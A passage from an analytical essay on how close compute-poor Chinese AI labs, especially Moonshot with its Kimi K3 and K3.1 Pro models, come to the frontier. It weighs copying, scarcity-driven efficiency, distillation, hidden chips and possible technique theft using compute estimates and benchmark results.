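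Copying fails the test because the leading companies also learn from laboratories with less compute. Researchers move from OpenAI to smaller companies such as Mistral, but they also move to the leaders from universities, which have very little compute. American companies learn from Chinese models too. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (Gordon, 2026) reports that Cursor used Kimi to help build its coding agent, and that Thinking Machines used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for its own model.

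Epoch AI also looked at research on how companies benefit from each other's work. One paper found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3 percent when other firms in the same technology raise their research spending by 10 percent. This finding doesn't suggest an effect large enough to offset a tenfold shortage of compute, though Epoch AI acknowledges that market value isn't a measure of training efficiency.

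This argument applies less well to theft than to ordinary copying. The leaders can learn from Moonshot and DeepSeek because both companies publish their methods. A rival that stole techniques and kept its own work secret would learn from the leaders without teaching them anything. The test also leaves out the extra lead that a secret gives its owner, which theft can erase even if the original tenfold gap remains.

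### Whether scarcity makes laboratories more efficient

Chinese developers often say that their lack of chips pushes them to invent. Gordon reports that Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said it "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency". *Scarcity Is a Systems Architect* (McNulty, 2026) makes the same argument, using the example of Mooncake, the software that runs Moonshot's models for its users.

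The chip's arithmetic units limit a model's speed while it reads a prompt, and the chip's memory speed limits it while it writes the answer. Companies used to run both phases on the same chips, which left part of each chip idle much of the time. Mooncake gives each phase its own machines. It also keeps the stored keys and values from earlier prompts in cheap, otherwise unused memory, and sends each new request to the machine that already holds the most of its text. It rejects requests that it predicts it can't answer in time, before wasting any computation on them. McNulty describes the export controls as a forced research subsidy for Chinese software.

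Mooncake is a good example of scarcity leading to efficient engineering, but it saves chips mainly when people use a model. It helps training indirectly, by freeing chips or reducing the compute needed to generate answers for reinforcement learning. Moonshot also made the software public, so a leading laboratory can install it on a much larger cluster and save more chips in total.

The main reply to the scarcity argument is that a laboratory with fewer chips can run only fewer or smaller experiments. Moonshot's own figures allow a rough check on which effect is stronger. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) reports that the company's July 2026 model has about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of Kimi K2, released a year earlier. That gain includes the effects of new designs, better data and better training recipes. It is close to the slower estimate of yearly progress for the whole field, 2.8-fold,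 and well below the faster one, tenfold. Scarcity may well have steered Moonshot's research towards efficiency, but the figure gives no reason to think that Moonshot finds efficient techniques faster than the leaders do.

### Kimi K3 and the prediction of July 2026

On 9 July 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis called Chinese laboratories "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier" in a report on Meta's AI laboratory, *The Future of Meta Superintelligence* (Kan, Martin-Prin and colleagues, 2026). A week later, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. According to McNulty, K3 took first place in the evaluator Arena's front-end coding ranking with a score of 1,679, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reports that K3 also finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's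 flagship until June, in Arena's broader text ranking.

Front-end coding, or building the part of a website that users see, is a narrow skill. Moonshot AI wrote that K3 still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall, with a "noticeable gap in user experience". In the company's launch table, K3 beat Fable 5 on three of eight coding tests and GPT-5.6 Sol on six. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, K3 scored 43.5 without tools, while Fable 5 scored 53.3 and even Opus 4.8 scored 49.8.

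The Decoder reports that K3 also trailed the best American models by a wide margin on tests of exploiting software flaws, and raises distillation as a possible reason. CAISI's preliminary estimate of K3's hacking ability comes from a single benchmark of 41 tasks, so its margin of error is larger than those for the other models.

K3 therefore shows that a laboratory with little compute can come close to the frontier, contrary to what many readers took from the SemiAnalysis report. It doesn't refute the report's literal claim, that such laboratories can't truly reach the frontier. The result still surprised analysts, who had not expected a Chinese model as strong as Fable until early 2027, according to Gordon.

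### What went into K3

Nobody outside Moonshot knows how much compute K3 took. The company has not disclosed its chips, training time or number of training tokens, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, a Chinese article on K3's pretraining. The article guesses that Moonshot had several thousand chips equivalent to Nvidia's H100 generation, but no large installation of the newer GB200 systems.

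The size of the model allows a rough estimate. K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, as Moonshot AI's model card states. *Kimi K2* (2025) gives 32 billion for K2, which Moonshot trained on 15.5 trillion tokens. If K3 saw the same number of tokens, its pretraining took

6 × 104 billion × 15.5 trillion ≈ 9.7×10²⁴ FLOP

Four thousand H100s running at 35 percent of their peak speed could do that in about 80 days, which fits the guess about Moonshot's chips. With twice as many tokens, the total would be 1.9×10²⁵ FLOP. The largest known training run used 25 to 50 times as much compute as these two estimates, and K3 would have needed about 80 trillion tokens to reach a tenth of that run's compute.

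McNulty writes that Moonshot did not catch up by acquiring more compute, but K3 would have taken 3.25 times as much compute as K2 on the same number of tokens. That exceeds the 2.5-fold gain from better techniques and data. Moonshot, a laboratory known for efficiency, decided that it also needed a larger model, and its technical report on K3 argues for more scale. According to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, the report says that open developers had made fast progress in reinforcement learning and long reasoning while mostly leaving their models at around a trillion weights.

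K3's techniques come from several places. In 69 of its 93 layers, it replaces ordinary attention with a memory of fixed size, a grid of numbers S. For each token with key k and value v, the model updates the grid in two steps:

u = β × (v − (D × S)ᵀ × k)

new S = D × S + k × uᵀ

D fades the old contents, as the forget gate in an LSTM does, and ᵀ swaps a grid's rows and columns. (D × S)ᵀ × k is what the faded memory returns for the key k. The update corrects the memory only by the difference between this and the new value, scaled by β. The work in these layers therefore grows only in proportion to the length of the text, as in an LSTM.

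*Kimi K3, The Manos, The Mythos, The Legendos* (Chen, Choudhari and colleagues, 2026) explains that Moonshot developed this version from DeltaNet, a published design. The other 24 layers use a form of DeepSeek's latent attention. A Moonshot researcher said the company kept latent attention because it had found nothing better and did not want to change too many parts of the design at once. Moonshot was therefore still careful about risk, despite its limited compute.

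Moonshot developed another component itself. In an ordinary Transformer, each layer receives the sum of what the earlier layers produced. K3's layers can instead draw selectively on those earlier results, much as attention draws selectively on earlier tokens. Chen and colleagues report a compute-equivalent gain of 1.25 for this change. Moonshot has published the method, so the leaders can get the same gain.

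A rival with better training techniques may be able to train a competitive model with relatively few chips and still lack the compute to offer it to many customers. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* notes that Moonshot had to pause new subscriptions because it lacked the compute to serve them. It charged $15 per million output tokens for K3, compared with $0.87 for DeepSeek V4 and $50 for Fable 5. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) points out that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for American models. McNulty attributes the price to a shortage of capacity.

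### K3.1 Pro and the moving frontier

Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October. It built the model by giving K3 substantially more reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), and did not train a new base model. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that the model scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index at launch, behind only Claude Opus 5.5 at 58. Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon all scored 53.

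Six weeks later, K3.1 Pro trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If the index used the same tests on both dates, newer closed models had quadrupled the gap. The blog Interconnects calls this pattern "perpetual catch-up", in which open models soon make a given task cheap while the best closed ones move on to more valuable tasks.

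Raschka's figures show the same movement in days. K3 was 95 days behind the closed models when its weights came out, and K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind on 4 November. A month later, K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days because Moonshot had released nothing better. Measuring on release day therefore shows a rival's lag at its smallest. Raschka also warns that the leaders may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

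Another contender, Alibaba, previewed the 2.4-trillion-weight Qwen3.8-Max within days of K3's release. In April 2026 Epoch AI noted that most of Alibaba's models were open-weight, but that it had kept its best ones closed since mid-2024. Closed weights make it harder for other laboratories to learn from a model. If more compute-poor companies kept their best models closed, the leaders would learn less from them, and Epoch AI's objection to copying would be somewhat weaker.

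Compute alone doesn't explain who is ahead, though. The best American open-weight model in early December was Ergo, from Amazon, one of the world's largest cloud companies. It was 177 days behind, almost twice as far as K3.1 Pro. Kan and colleagues projected that Meta would have more AI compute than either OpenAI or Anthropic by the end of 2026, yet in October its Muse Wonder ranked below K3.1 Pro on the Intelligence Index (Franzen, 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). Meta will use a good part of that compute for advertising and recommendations, and had rebuilt its research team only the year before. Companies like these, with plenty of chips but weaker models, might gain more from a stolen training technique than any laboratory with little compute could.

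### Why the record cannot isolate theft

Chinese companies have more chips than official sales suggest. According to Just Security, an American official said in February 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on smuggled Blackwell chips, Nvidia's fastest. Other companies have rented chips through foreign cloud services or carried their training data to clusters in Southeast Asia. Chinese-made chips make the total harder to estimate. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines a claim by Meituan, a delivery company, that it trained a trillion-weight model on 50,000 of them. If a rival has twice the compute that outsiders think, the hidden chips account for half of its apparent advantage in efficiency.

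Distillation has a similar effect on the estimates. Some researchers have tried to trace it by comparing the words and phrases that different models overuse. One analysis suggests that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's, but Epoch AI is unsure how strong this evidence is.

By a rough calculation, the rivals could be only four months behind without having stolen any techniques. A four-month lag corresponds to a 2.4- to 3.7-fold gap in effective compute. If the actual gap is tenfold, the rivals have made up a factor of about 3 to 4 from all sources. Distillation alone could account for that, since Epoch AI guesses that it narrows the gap severalfold. So could hidden chips combined with a smaller benefit from distillation. Stolen techniques may still have contributed, particularly if distillation helps less than Epoch AI thinks.

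The timing of a rival's progress also doesn't show whether theft helped. Rivals usually match a new capability within months, and would do so whether they had stolen the method, worked it out from published hints or hired someone who knew it. Telling these explanations apart would require a laboratory's internal records, such as the results of matched training runs with and without the stolen technique.
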